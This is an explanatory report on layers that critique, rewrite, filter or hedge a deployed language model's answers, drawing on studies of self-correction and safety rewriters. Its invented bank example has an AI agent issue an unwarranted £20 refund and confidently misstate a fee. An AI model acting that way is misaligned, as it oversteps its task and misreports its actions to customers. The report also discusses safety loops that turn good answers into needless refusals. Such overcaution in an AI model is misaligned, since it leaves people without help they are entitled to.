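# What output-rewriting layers can and cannot fix in deployed models

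## What is an output-rewriting layer, and what can it reach?

An output-rewriting layer is a step that a company adds to run after a language model produces an answer. It may revise, reword, replace or block the answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. The upstream model is the model that produces the answer, and the draft is that answer before the layer changes it.

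Many companies rent a model over the internet without access to its weights, so such a layer is their only way to change the text their customers read. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists this lack of access first among the obstacles to correcting a model by training it. An operator can also switch a method that needs no training on or off quickly and at low cost, according to *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026). When a new jailbreak appears (a prompt crafted to get a model past its safety training), the operator need not wait for a new model. One layer can also serve many models. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained one correcting model and attached it to 11 upstream models. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a set of filters that works with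 any text or image model on its Bedrock service, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

These layers add time and computation, and repeated rewriting adds so much that Si and colleagues left it out of their tests. When an AWS customer's filter blocks a reply, the customer still pays for generating and checking it.

### The four kinds

Pan and colleagues break correction into three parts. A language model turns a prompt into a draft. A critic receives the prompt and the draft and returns feedback, which may be a score or a written comment. A refiner receives the prompt, the draft and the feedback, and returns a new answer. *FactCorrector* (2026) still uses the same three functions. This scheme makes it easy to state how the kinds of layer differ.

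A critique-and-revise loop has both a critic and a refiner. Often the upstream model does both jobs, with one prompt to find faults in the draft and another to fix them. Feedback can also come from outside the model, such as an error message from a code interpreter or a search result that contradicts the draft. The loop can repeat on its own output until the critic accepts the answer or the operator's limit on rounds is reached.

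A rewriter is a second model that receives the prompt and the first model's draft and returns a new answer in one pass, with no separate critique. The correcting model in *Aligner* is an example.

A filter is a classifier that reads the output, usually along with the prompt, and computes a score. If the score is below a threshold, the output goes through unchanged; if it is above, the user gets a fixed message instead. The chosen threshold is the filter's operating point, and it determines both how many bad outputs the filter lets through and how many good ones it blocks. Some commercial filters can do more than pass or block an output. The personal data filter described in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* can block a reply, replace a detected name with a placeholder and let the rest through, or only report what it found. Replacing a name is a very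 narrow form of rewriting, in which a classifier decides where to make the change.

A confidence editor changes how much certainty an answer expresses but keeps its claim. Some editors change only a probability attached to the answer. Others change the wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these. The system first estimates how confident the draft sounds. It then corrects that estimate using past answers marked right or wrong, so that stated confidence comes closer to how often the statements are true (a match called calibration). Next it looks up hedging phrases whose strength, as rated by a panel of language models, fits the corrected estimate. Finally, a language model rewrites the draft with those phrases, because correcting the estimate alone doesn't change the text.

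### What falls outside the definition

Training changes the model's weights, and therefore its drafts. An input filter acts on the prompt. As AWS describes the process, when a prompt fails the check, the service returns a preset message and discards whatever the model was producing, so there is no draft to correct. Internal methods change the model's hidden states while it is computing. A common one adds a fixed vector to those states to push the text toward refusal, for example. This requires read and write access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model does not have.

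Rewriting layers are harder to separate from decoding methods, which adjust the scores a model assigns to each possible next word before any finished draft exists. A survey by Si and colleagues groups the two as output-level methods and concludes that all such methods need access to those scores and therefore suit only models with open weights. That is right for decoding but too strict for a layer that reads finished text, since Ji and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-4 and Claude 2 without access to either model's parameters. The survey also classes as input-level a scheme in which a verifier labels a finished draft safe or harmful and the system refuses if the label is harmful, which this report would call a filter. Whether a method has a draft to work on and leaves the weights unchanged matters more than its place in a taxonomy.

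### The composition formula

Ji and colleagues write the combined system as a single probability. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for a possible draft and *y′* for the final answer, it is

$$P(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y} P_{\text{upstream}}(y \mid x)\; P_{\text{layer}}(y' \mid x, y)$$

The chance that the final output is *y′* is the sum, over all possible drafts, of the chance that the upstream model writes the draft multiplied by the chance that the layer turns that draft into *y′*.

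The four kinds differ only in the second factor. A filter with a fixed threshold gives it a very simple form: the layer either returns *y* unchanged or returns the preset message, with certainty in each case. An editor that works as intended moves probability only among answers that make the same claim. For a critique-and-revise loop the factor is itself a sum, this time over the possible critiques *c*:

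$$P_{\text{layer}}(y' \mid x, y) = \sum_{c} P_{\text{critic}}(c \mid x, y)\; P_{\text{refiner}}(y' \mid x, y, c)$$

A capable refiner is therefore of little use behind a critic that seldom spots the error.

The first factor does not depend on the layer. However good the layer is, the upstream model will keep writing the same drafts at the same rates in response to the same prompt. This is true even when the upstream model critiques its own drafts, because the critique is a separate call with a different prompt and does not change the model's weights.

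The second factor depends only on *x* and *y*. A price list, an account record or a database query result can influence the final answer only if the operator passes it to the layer or the layer's model happens to have learned it. A layer that receives only the question and the draft has to judge factual claims from memory, much as the upstream model did.

Suppose the upstream model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the layer repairs 70% of wrong drafts (its recovery rate) but spoils 2% of correct ones (its harm rate). The combined system is then right 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 of the time, or 95.2%. If the upstream model is already right 98% of the time, the same layer lowers accuracy slightly, to 97.4%. The layer helps only when the model's error rate times the recovery rate exceeds its rate of correct answers times the harm rate. A company therefore can't decide whether to install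 the layer from its recovery rate alone.

Si and colleagues also hold that output-level methods only refine what the base model was already inclined to produce. This is a fair description of decoding methods, which re-weight the model's own options for the next word. But the formula doesn't limit a rewriter in this way, because a second model can return an answer that the upstream model would almost never have written. This can make the answer better or worse, depending on which model is more accurate.

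### Where an output can go

The formula covers one prompt and one answer. In a working product, copies of an output can go to several places. One goes to the user's screen, and another goes into the conversation history, which the application sends back to the model with the next message. If the output is a tool call (a structured request to run software, such as querying a database or sending money), it goes to the tool. Copies may also end up in a log and, months later, in the training data for a new model. A layer on one of these paths doesn't change the copies on the others.

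AWS says its personal-data filter covers text prompts and replies, but not the arguments that a model writes into a tool call. If the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes into the file unmasked. The filter also doesn't cover the results that a tool returns to the model. The request field in the invocation logs keeps the original text regardless of what the filter does. The filter's trace output also includes the original value of each item it matched, so that the application can use it.

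The text a user sees can also differ from the text in the conversation history. Some of Anthropic's Claude models reason in writing before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that customers see either a summary of this reasoning, written by a different model, or nothing. The reasoning model never receives the summary. Instead, the conversation history carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the application must pass back unchanged. This commercial rewriter therefore changes only what is displayed.

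Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a classifier that can block a reply partway through. The application must then remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the history, to avoid further refusals.

An output-rewriting layer can change the upstream model's weights only if its outputs are used as training data. Ji and colleagues propose collecting the corrected answers and training the upstream model on them. That takes a separate training run, which somebody has to decide on and pay for.

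### A bank's assistant gets a fee wrong

A bank charges £45 for an international transfer, and a customer asks why that amount has left her account. The bank's assistant is an agent, meaning a model that pursues a task over several steps by making tool calls and reading the results. It credits her with £20 through a tool call, then tells her, without expressing any doubt, that the fee is £25, that the bank overcharged her, and that it has refunded the difference.

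The case is invented, but its setting closely resembles the simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which has about 700 documents on products, fees and procedures. The bank's database is separate from the record of the conversation, and the assistant can change the database only through tools. In one task, a customer wants to close a card because of the annual fee. The right outcome is a one-year waiver, which the assistant grants by setting a flag on the account. Promising the waiver in a reply would not set the flag. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a banking task in which an assistant succeeds only if the records end up correct and the customer has been told every required fact. The wrong fee and the wrong refund in the invented case are therefore separate faults, even though the same mistaken belief caused both.

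A chatbot's false statement can have consequences by itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although no such policy existed, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

Suppose the bank checks the assistant's final message with a critique-and-revise loop. If the critic has access to the fee schedule, it can flag the £25 fee and the refiner can change it to £45. Without the schedule, the critic may well accept the draft. Even after the fee is corrected, the refiner has to keep or delete the sentence reporting the refund. If it keeps the sentence, the customer reads that the fee is £45 and that she has been refunded £20 for an overcharge that never happened. If it deletes the sentence, the message omits a refund that has already been made.

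A rewriter is in the same position, with one pass to detect the problem. One trained to improve tone or remove harmful content may state the same wrong figure more politely. A filter built to catch abuse or card numbers would let the message through. One built to catch unsupported claims might block it, and the customer would see a stock apology, learn nothing about the fee, and later find an unexplained £20 on her statement. The confidence editor would change the message to say that the fee is probably £25 and that she may want to check. This reflects the assistant's reliability more accurately, but the figure is still wrong.

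Under all four arrangements the £20 stays in her account, because the layer sits between the model and the customer, while the refund went from the model to the bank's systems. The bank's ordinary controls might not stop the refund either. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested an AI operator in a business application after switching off the protections designed for the operator. Two changes to the wrong record got past the application's own checks, because the user had permission to make such changes and the requests were well formed. A £20 credit to a real customer, from an assistant authorised to issue credits, could pass the bank's checks for the same reasons.

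When the customer asks a follow-up question, the upstream model reads whichever version of its answer the bank's software stored. If the software stored the draft, the model reads £25 and may well build on it; if it stored the corrected message, the model reads £45. Neither choice changes the model's weights, so it is just as likely to answer £25 when another customer asks the same question in a new conversation.

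## Does asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer improve it?

Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer sometimes improves it. Revision corrects some wrong answers but also makes some correct ones wrong. The net effect depends largely on how often the first answers were right and whether the model has anything to check them against.

### How the loop runs

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts written to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Given a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, the model criticises the reply as an invasion of privacy. Given a second fixed instruction to remove the harmful content, it rewrites the reply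 to advise against the hack. The steps can be repeated on the new reply, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution". Anthropic used the revised replies as training data, but an operator can run the same prompts on a deployed model.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general method that works without changing the model's weights. One model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision, with a different prompt for each. The feedback prompt contains worked examples, which steer the model towards naming a specific fault and a specific fix. For example, if the task is to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to *N*, and the draft loops through them all, the model points out that this is slow and recommends the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2. It then uses the formula in the revision. Every later revision prompt also includes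 all the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

The loop needs a stopping rule. Madaan and colleagues stopped when the feedback indicated that the answer was good enough, or after four rounds. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5 answer the same engineering prompt repeatedly until two successive answers closely agreed, with a limit of five attempts. A judge preferred the final answer to the first in 75 of 100 trials, but GPT-5 did the writing, comparing and judging. Successive answers can also share a mistake, and Freeman and colleagues warn that stability doesn't guarantee correctness.

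### Early gains and early objections

Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticise and revise their own answers on seven tasks. Revision did well where a reader could see the fault by comparing the draft with the request. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, the average score rose from 29.0 to 49.7 over three rounds, with more than half of the gain in the first round. Specific feedback also helped ChatGPT reverse the sentiment of reviews. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 when it revised without any.

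In mathematics, the loop barely improved accuracy. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have missed at least three-quarters of the wrong answers. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points, which shows that the model could fix errors it had failed to find.

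*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that accuracy sometimes fell after they tried. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model alone had succeeded on general tasks. It found that self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning for correction, and on a few unusually suitable tasks. Checking whether a sentence includes all the required words is probably one of these tasks, because the prompt lists the words.

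Those results come from older models, and later evidence is more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods on seven sets of questions, averaging over several models. The *Self-Refine* loop raised accuracy on all six sets where it was tested, by 1.1 to 22.1 points. Reflexion, a loop in which the model writes reflections on its failed attempts, lowered accuracy on five of six sets when it ran without tools. The 22.1-point gain came on GPQA, a set of hard science questions where the models started at 18.6%. That is worse than guessing if the questions kept their usual four options, so some of the gain may come from the second pass repairing answers in an unusable format.

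### When revision pays

Revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a correct one, and an average gain combines the two effects. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted them separately for 29 open-weight models, using questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Each model answered a question, then received the question and its answer with an instruction to reconsider, but no new evidence. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Of the 20 models that did worse on BoolQ, 12 lost less than one point.

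As with any layer, the net change is the share of answers repaired minus the share spoiled. With *a* for the initial accuracy, *r* for the recovery rate and *h* for the harm rate, that is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

This is positive when *r* > *a*(*r* + *h*), which gives a break-even accuracy:

$$a < \frac{r}{r+h}$$

Above that level, the loop does more damage than good.

Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89.3% of the 3,270 BoolQ questions correctly. Revision corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and spoiled 159 of its 2,921 correct ones, a harm rate of 5.4%. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy if the model starts above the break-even point of 35.0 / (35.0 + 5.4), or about 87%, as it did here. The corrections added 3.7 points and the new errors removed 4.9, for a net loss of 1.1 points after rounding. Accuracy fell even though revision was more than six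 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one.

The table applies the same calculation to four more of Zhang's cases.

| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
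| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 |

Olmo corrected a much smaller share of its errors than Llama-3.1-70B, but its score still rose because it rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, yet gained 25.5 points because it started with so few correct answers.

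That last gain is weak evidence of what revision would do in a normal deployment. Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 81.6% on GSM8K, so its 17.4% in Zhang's test probably reflects the test's prompts and its method of reading answers. If the recovery and harm rates stayed the same at a starting accuracy of 81.6%, revision would lower the model's accuracy by about nine points. Those rates might well change, so an operator has good reason to measure starting accuracy, recovery rate and harm rate on its own product.

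The wording of the instruction also affects how often revisions help or harm. Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ drafts with five different instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Urging the models to change their answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

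### Why better models gain less

Rearranging the formula shows that revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate divided by the harm rate exceeds *a* / (1 − *a*). At 80% accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than 4 times the harm rate. At 90% it must be more than 9 times, and at 98% more than 49 times. A better model may also spoil fewer correct answers, but its harm rate has to fall very fast for revision to keep helping. Its remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot.

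*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested five models on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and had each model check its own reasoning step by step. Self-checking lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.2%. Only Llama 3.1 8B improved, rising from 66.6%, the lowest starting score, to 74.3%. The other four models started between 77.8% and 80.7% and lost about three to six points each. On smaller samples, accuracy also fell with self-checking, from 86.7% to 84.3% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 85.0% to 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

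Models trained to reason at length before answering have often already done some of the checking and revising that a correction loop would add. Tie and colleagues found that extra correction changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, only slightly on most tests and made it slower to respond. They attribute this to its training, which they say had already built in checking and reflection and so left fewer errors for an added layer to catch.

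### Deciding when to revise

An operator can avoid revising every answer by using a gate, a small classifier that selects which drafts go through the loop. Zhang's gates used signals available before any revision, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the answer's length, and whether it was in the required format. The break-even rule then applies to the answers the gate selects. Even a model that is right 90% of the time can gain if the gate selects a group of answers of which only 60% are right.

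For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. The gate let through 276 repairs and 106 harmful changes. A gate adds little where revision nearly always helps, and it can block useful revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy on Corr2Cause rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate.

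A gate is therefore worth having when revision corrects many answers and harms many others on the same task, and the draft contains some sign of which will happen. Training a gate requires questions with known answers, which an operator can also use to compare the gate with never revising and always revising. Zhang's procedure for choosing among these three policies still gave lower accuracy than the original answers in ten of 82 combinations of model and test. The gate results are provisional because Zhang could not confirm in every case that the questions used to tune a gate were separate from those used to test it.

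### Errors in the model's own text

One reason that critics miss errors is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and changed nothing else. If a model can correct the error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct it in its own reply. Tsui defines the blind spot as

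$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on errors ranging from slips in simple sums to faulty steps in long solutions. Among closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

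Tsui traces much of this blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of course, while the typical example in two large datasets written by reasoning models contains dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training.

This suggests that a critique prompt should present the draft as somebody else's text in a new message. The benefit may be small for real mistakes, though. Most of Tsui's errors were planted, and the model might never have made them itself. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as the user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

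### When the critic is always right

Even perfect criticism won't improve an answer if the refiner can't act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the refiner alone by replacing the critic with a program that correctly reported every remaining fault. The tasks had requirements that software can check, such as writing an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases, putting given words in given positions, or avoiding forbidden words. For a length task, the feedback gave the current count, the target and the number of words to add or delete. Each of 19 models attempted three types of task, with 480 cases per type and up to eight revisions per case.

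The share of cases that ended with every requirement met ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The strongest models of mid-2026 therefore almost always succeed when given exact feedback about short texts, but the cheaper models that many companies run are less reliable. Size is a poor guide to which of these will do well. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, well ahead of Qwen3 32B at 56.0%. Better first drafts don't explain Llama's lead, because when it and three other models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama finished between 42.5 and 77.1 points ahead.

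Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Runs that had repeated a draft were much less likely to succeed later. For two models stuck in this way, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt, keeping only the current draft and its faults. The chance that the next revision was new rose by more than 40 percentage points, but final success rose by only 10.8 points for one model and 5.0 for the other. Keeping the full history, as *Self-Refine* does, can therefore contribute to repetition, but removing it seldom leads to a successful answer. When a draft repeats, it is sensible to stop the loop and try something else.

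### Evidence from outside the model

Software tests, search results and company records can give a critic information that the model lacks. Tie and colleagues measured the effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, using the three question sets they considered hardest. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions about its own draft and answers them from memory, had a recovery rate of 40.8% and a harm rate of 7.5%. RARR, which searches for evidence before it revises, had rates of 47.1% and 4.5%. By the formula above, searching raised the break-even accuracy from about 84% to about 91%. Most of that improvement comes from the lower harm rate. Evidence can confirm that an answer is correct, which gives the model less reason to change it.

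Tools made a larger difference for Reflexion, which lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without them and raised it by 3.4 points with them. But CRITIC, which also checks drafts with tools, lowered accuracy by 9 points on the same problems. Tie and colleagues sorted the failures of correction methods on two hard tests and attributed 22% to wrong or outdated facts, including retrieved evidence, and about 15% to excessive use of tools.

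Kwon and colleagues obtained a bigger gain by training a separate verifier that compares each reasoning step with the supplied passages and explains how to fix unsupported steps. Average accuracy rose to 85.6%, compared with 75.2% when the models checked themselves. The stronger GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained about three points over their unchecked answers. The upstream models were given the same passages, so access to evidence cannot explain the whole gain. The verifier's training mattered, and so did its timing, because it intervenes before an error can affect later steps. Guidance on what to do next also helped more than an explanation of the error. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 85.4% with guidance alone and 77.9% with explanation alone.

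The same researchers also removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when it detected the gap. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. In the bank example, a critic like this would look up the fee schedule when it found nothing to support the £25.

### Loops aimed at safety

Safety is a more favourable case for self-criticism, because a model can often recognise a harmful reply from the text alone. It doesn't need to look anything up to see that a message gives instructions for breaking into a network. Bai and colleagues found that repeated critique and revision made replies progressively less harmful, and that writing a critique first worked better than revising directly.

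Si and colleagues describe two later methods that run such loops while the model is in use. In Break the Breakout, the model criticises and revises its draft until it meets safety criteria or reaches a limit. In RAIN, the model scores its own partial answer, and if the score is too low, the system goes back to an earlier word and generates a different continuation.

There is much less evidence on how these loops affect harmless answers. Bai and colleagues ran their revisions on prompts designed to provoke harm, so their results mainly measure the recovery rate. The harm rate here would be the share of good answers that the loop turns into refusals or needless warnings. Si and colleagues' survey lists tests against deliberate attacks for both Break the Breakout and RAIN, but it lists no tests for excessive refusal for either. Most customers of a bank or a shop ask harmless questions, so even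 with a low harm rate, the loop could worsen answers for more people than it protects.

### The cost in time

The steps of a critique-and-revise loop have to run in order, because the critic needs a finished draft and the refiner needs a finished critique. The user therefore either waits for the critique and revision or sees text that may change. With four full rounds, *Self-Refine* makes nine model calls where a plain answer takes one, and its prompts grow each time because they include earlier drafts and critiques. Si and colleagues found that only a few papers on methods of this general kind report time or memory use.

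Tie and colleagues reported the number of model calls and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used on 150 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A plain answer took one call and about 790 tokens, and was right 68.5% of the time. Reflexion with tools averaged four calls and about 1,700 tokens, and was right 74.5% of the time. RARR took two calls and about 530 tokens, and was right 76.3% of the time. A well-aimed search can therefore improve accuracy with fewer calls and tokens than a long exchange of the model with itself.

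A gate can save tokens by skipping some revisions. In Zhang's tests, the chosen policy typically avoided 56.5% of the extra tokens needed to revise every answer on BoolQ and 30% on GSM8K. It avoided only 2% on Corr2Cause, where revision helped most models.

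## Can a second model rewrite an unsafe or poor answer into a good one?

A second model can usually make an unsafe answer safe, but the rewritten answer is often less helpful than the original. The rewrite is more accurate only if the second model has information the first model lacked, or access to a reliable source.

A separate rewriter likely has an advantage over self-criticism because it reads a draft that another model wrote. Tsui found that models correct far fewer errors in their own replies than in a user's message. A developer can also train the rewriter solely to correct drafts.

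### Training a model to correct

Ji and colleagues trained Aligner on triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. They gathered 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then corrected the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which produced about 50,000 triples. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged, so the triples include examples of when not to rewrite.

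With *x* for the question, *y*ₒ for the original answer, *y*꜀ for the correction and *φ* for the rewriter's weights, the training loss is

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_{\phi}(y_c \mid x, y_o)\right]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all triples. The loss falls as the rewriter assigns a higher probability to the reference correction.

The upstream model doesn't appear in this loss, and the composition formula shows why it needn't. The combined system's chance of producing *y*꜀ is a sum over every draft that the upstream model might write. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

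$$P(y_c \mid x) \;\geq\; P_{\text{upstream}}(y_o \mid x)\; P_{\phi}(y_c \mid x, y_o)$$

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

$$-\log P(y_c \mid x) \;\leq\; -\log P_{\phi}(y_c \mid x, y_o) \;-\; \log P_{\text{upstream}}(y_o \mid x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *φ*, so training the rewriter lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss. This training doesn't require the upstream model's weights. The bound is loose if the upstream model would seldom write drafts like those in the triples, because the last term is then large.

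Ji and colleagues first trained the model to copy answers unchanged, using part of the data with each correction replaced by the original answer. They then trained it on the real corrections. The copying warm-up improved the final rewriter, but they found no easy way to choose how much data to use for it.

Correcting is easier to learn than answering, mainly because the rewriter can copy much of a typical draft. It can keep the facts and structure and concentrate on the faults, which lets a small model correct a much larger one. Ji and colleagues found that Aligner's early layers largely determined how much to change and its later layers made the change. By adding a single vector to the model's internal states, they could vary the output smoothly from a plain copy to a heavy rewrite.

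Aligner's rewrites can change the advice as well as the tone. In one example, a parent is angry after catching their daughter watching forbidden videos on her tablet. Alpaca-7B's draft advises taking the tablet away. Aligner's version acknowledges the anger, drops that advice, and recommends an honest conversation and a way for the girl to earn back her privileges.

### What Aligner's percentages measure

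Ji and colleagues tested rewriters with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on drafts from 11 upstream models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. These models are now several generations old. For the 7-billion-parameter rewriter, Ji and colleagues report an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results section.

The two figures come from different tests. The first is the average of the gains on conversations that call for empathy (82.5%) and on dialogue summaries (55.2%). The second, 21.9%, is the average of the helpfulness gains on BeaverTails (27.6%) and HarmfulQA (16.1%), two sets of prompts about harmful subjects. The second figure is more informative for a layer meant to make answers safe. Harmlessness on the same two sets rose by 23.8%.

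None of these percentages describes how much better an answer became. GPT-4, with human annotators checking its work, compared each rewritten answer with its draft, and the score is the net win rate:

$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

Without ties, a score of 21.9% would mean that the rewritten answer won 61% of the comparisons and lost 39%. GPT-4's instructions discouraged ties, so the true split may be close to that. A rewriter can therefore produce a substantial average gain and still make nearly two in five answers less helpful.

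GPT-4 also wrote some of the corrections in the training data, which could have biased its scores towards Aligner's style. But human evaluators gave similar scores in a separate check. When the smallest Aligner corrected GPT-4's drafts, its net win rate on harmlessness was 29.2% according to GPT-4 and 25.4% according to the human evaluators.

The gains depended heavily on the upstream model. On HarmfulQA, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner improved the harmlessness of Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, by 70.7%. It improved the harmlessness of Llama2-70B-Chat, which had a lot of safety training, by 4.1% and reduced its helpfulness by 6.6%. The break-even rule predicts this pattern.

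Longer answers may explain part of the remaining improvement. Claude 2 had the largest helpfulness gains on both sets of harmful prompts, and Aligner more than tripled the average length of its answers. But Aligner shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's answers by about a quarter. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, the smallest version of Aligner still raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate modestly, from 55.0% to 58.3%.

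Ji and colleagues also compared the 7-billion-parameter Aligner with two ways of prompting an upstream model to revise its own answer, the prompts from *Constitutional AI* and a general self-critique. Across four upstream models, Aligner came first in six of eight comparisons. With GPT-4, the strongest of the four, self-critique raised helpfulness more than Aligner did (26.6% against 17.5%), but Aligner raised harmlessness more (26.9% against 15.3%).

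### What a dedicated rewriter costs in usefulness

In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained a separate rewriter for each criterion, instead of one general rewriter for every purpose. They trained the rewriters on synthetic data from a prompted model, and used the same data to train small classifiers, called inspectors, that detect which criterion a draft fails and so help choose the rewriter. They report consistent improvements across several upstream models.

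In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) wrote 1,200 prompts in six fields, including healthcare, law and programming. Most were harmless, a quarter were borderline, and 15% were attacks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them, and an automated scorer rated 4,276 answers from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as safety, privacy, reliability and transparency. The overall score was below the pass mark of 7.0 for 426 answers (10.0%). Borderline prompts caused more failures than attacks did, because the models tended to refuse attacks.

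Verma and colleagues then tried three remedies on the 426 failures, with up to three attempts each. Block-and-retry discarded the answer and asked the same model again, with no feedback. Self-repair gave the model its answer and the scorer's comments. The third remedy sent the answer and comments to a dedicated rewriter, an open model tuned for safety. GPT-5.2 rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5. The failing answers had averaged 4.70 before any remedy.

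| Remedy | Passed, all eight qualities | Passed, five "fixable" qualities | Mean usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Self-repair with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Dedicated rewriter | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The dedicated rewriter fixed nearly everything by the scorer's standard, but it made the answers more than a fifth less useful. Its wording also differed more from the original. The answers it replaced were already useful, so a customer could well notice the difference.

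Much of the rewriter's lead over simply asking again comes from three qualities that most answers lack. Of the answers scored, 93.0% failed on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity. Scores on these qualities depend on such things as citations, acknowledgement that an AI wrote the answer, and a range of perspectives. When Verma and colleagues left the three qualities out, the lead shrank from 48 points to 17. An operator who doesn't need citations and disclosures in every reply would gain little from the rewriter to justify the loss.

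Block-and-retry does surprisingly well on the other five qualities for a method that gives the model no feedback. Chance probably helps, since the pass mark is only about one standard deviation below the average score of 7.45 for all 4,276 answers, and the model gets three fresh attempts to reach it. Any fair test of a rewriter needs to compare it with block-and-retry, because some failing answers would pass after another try.

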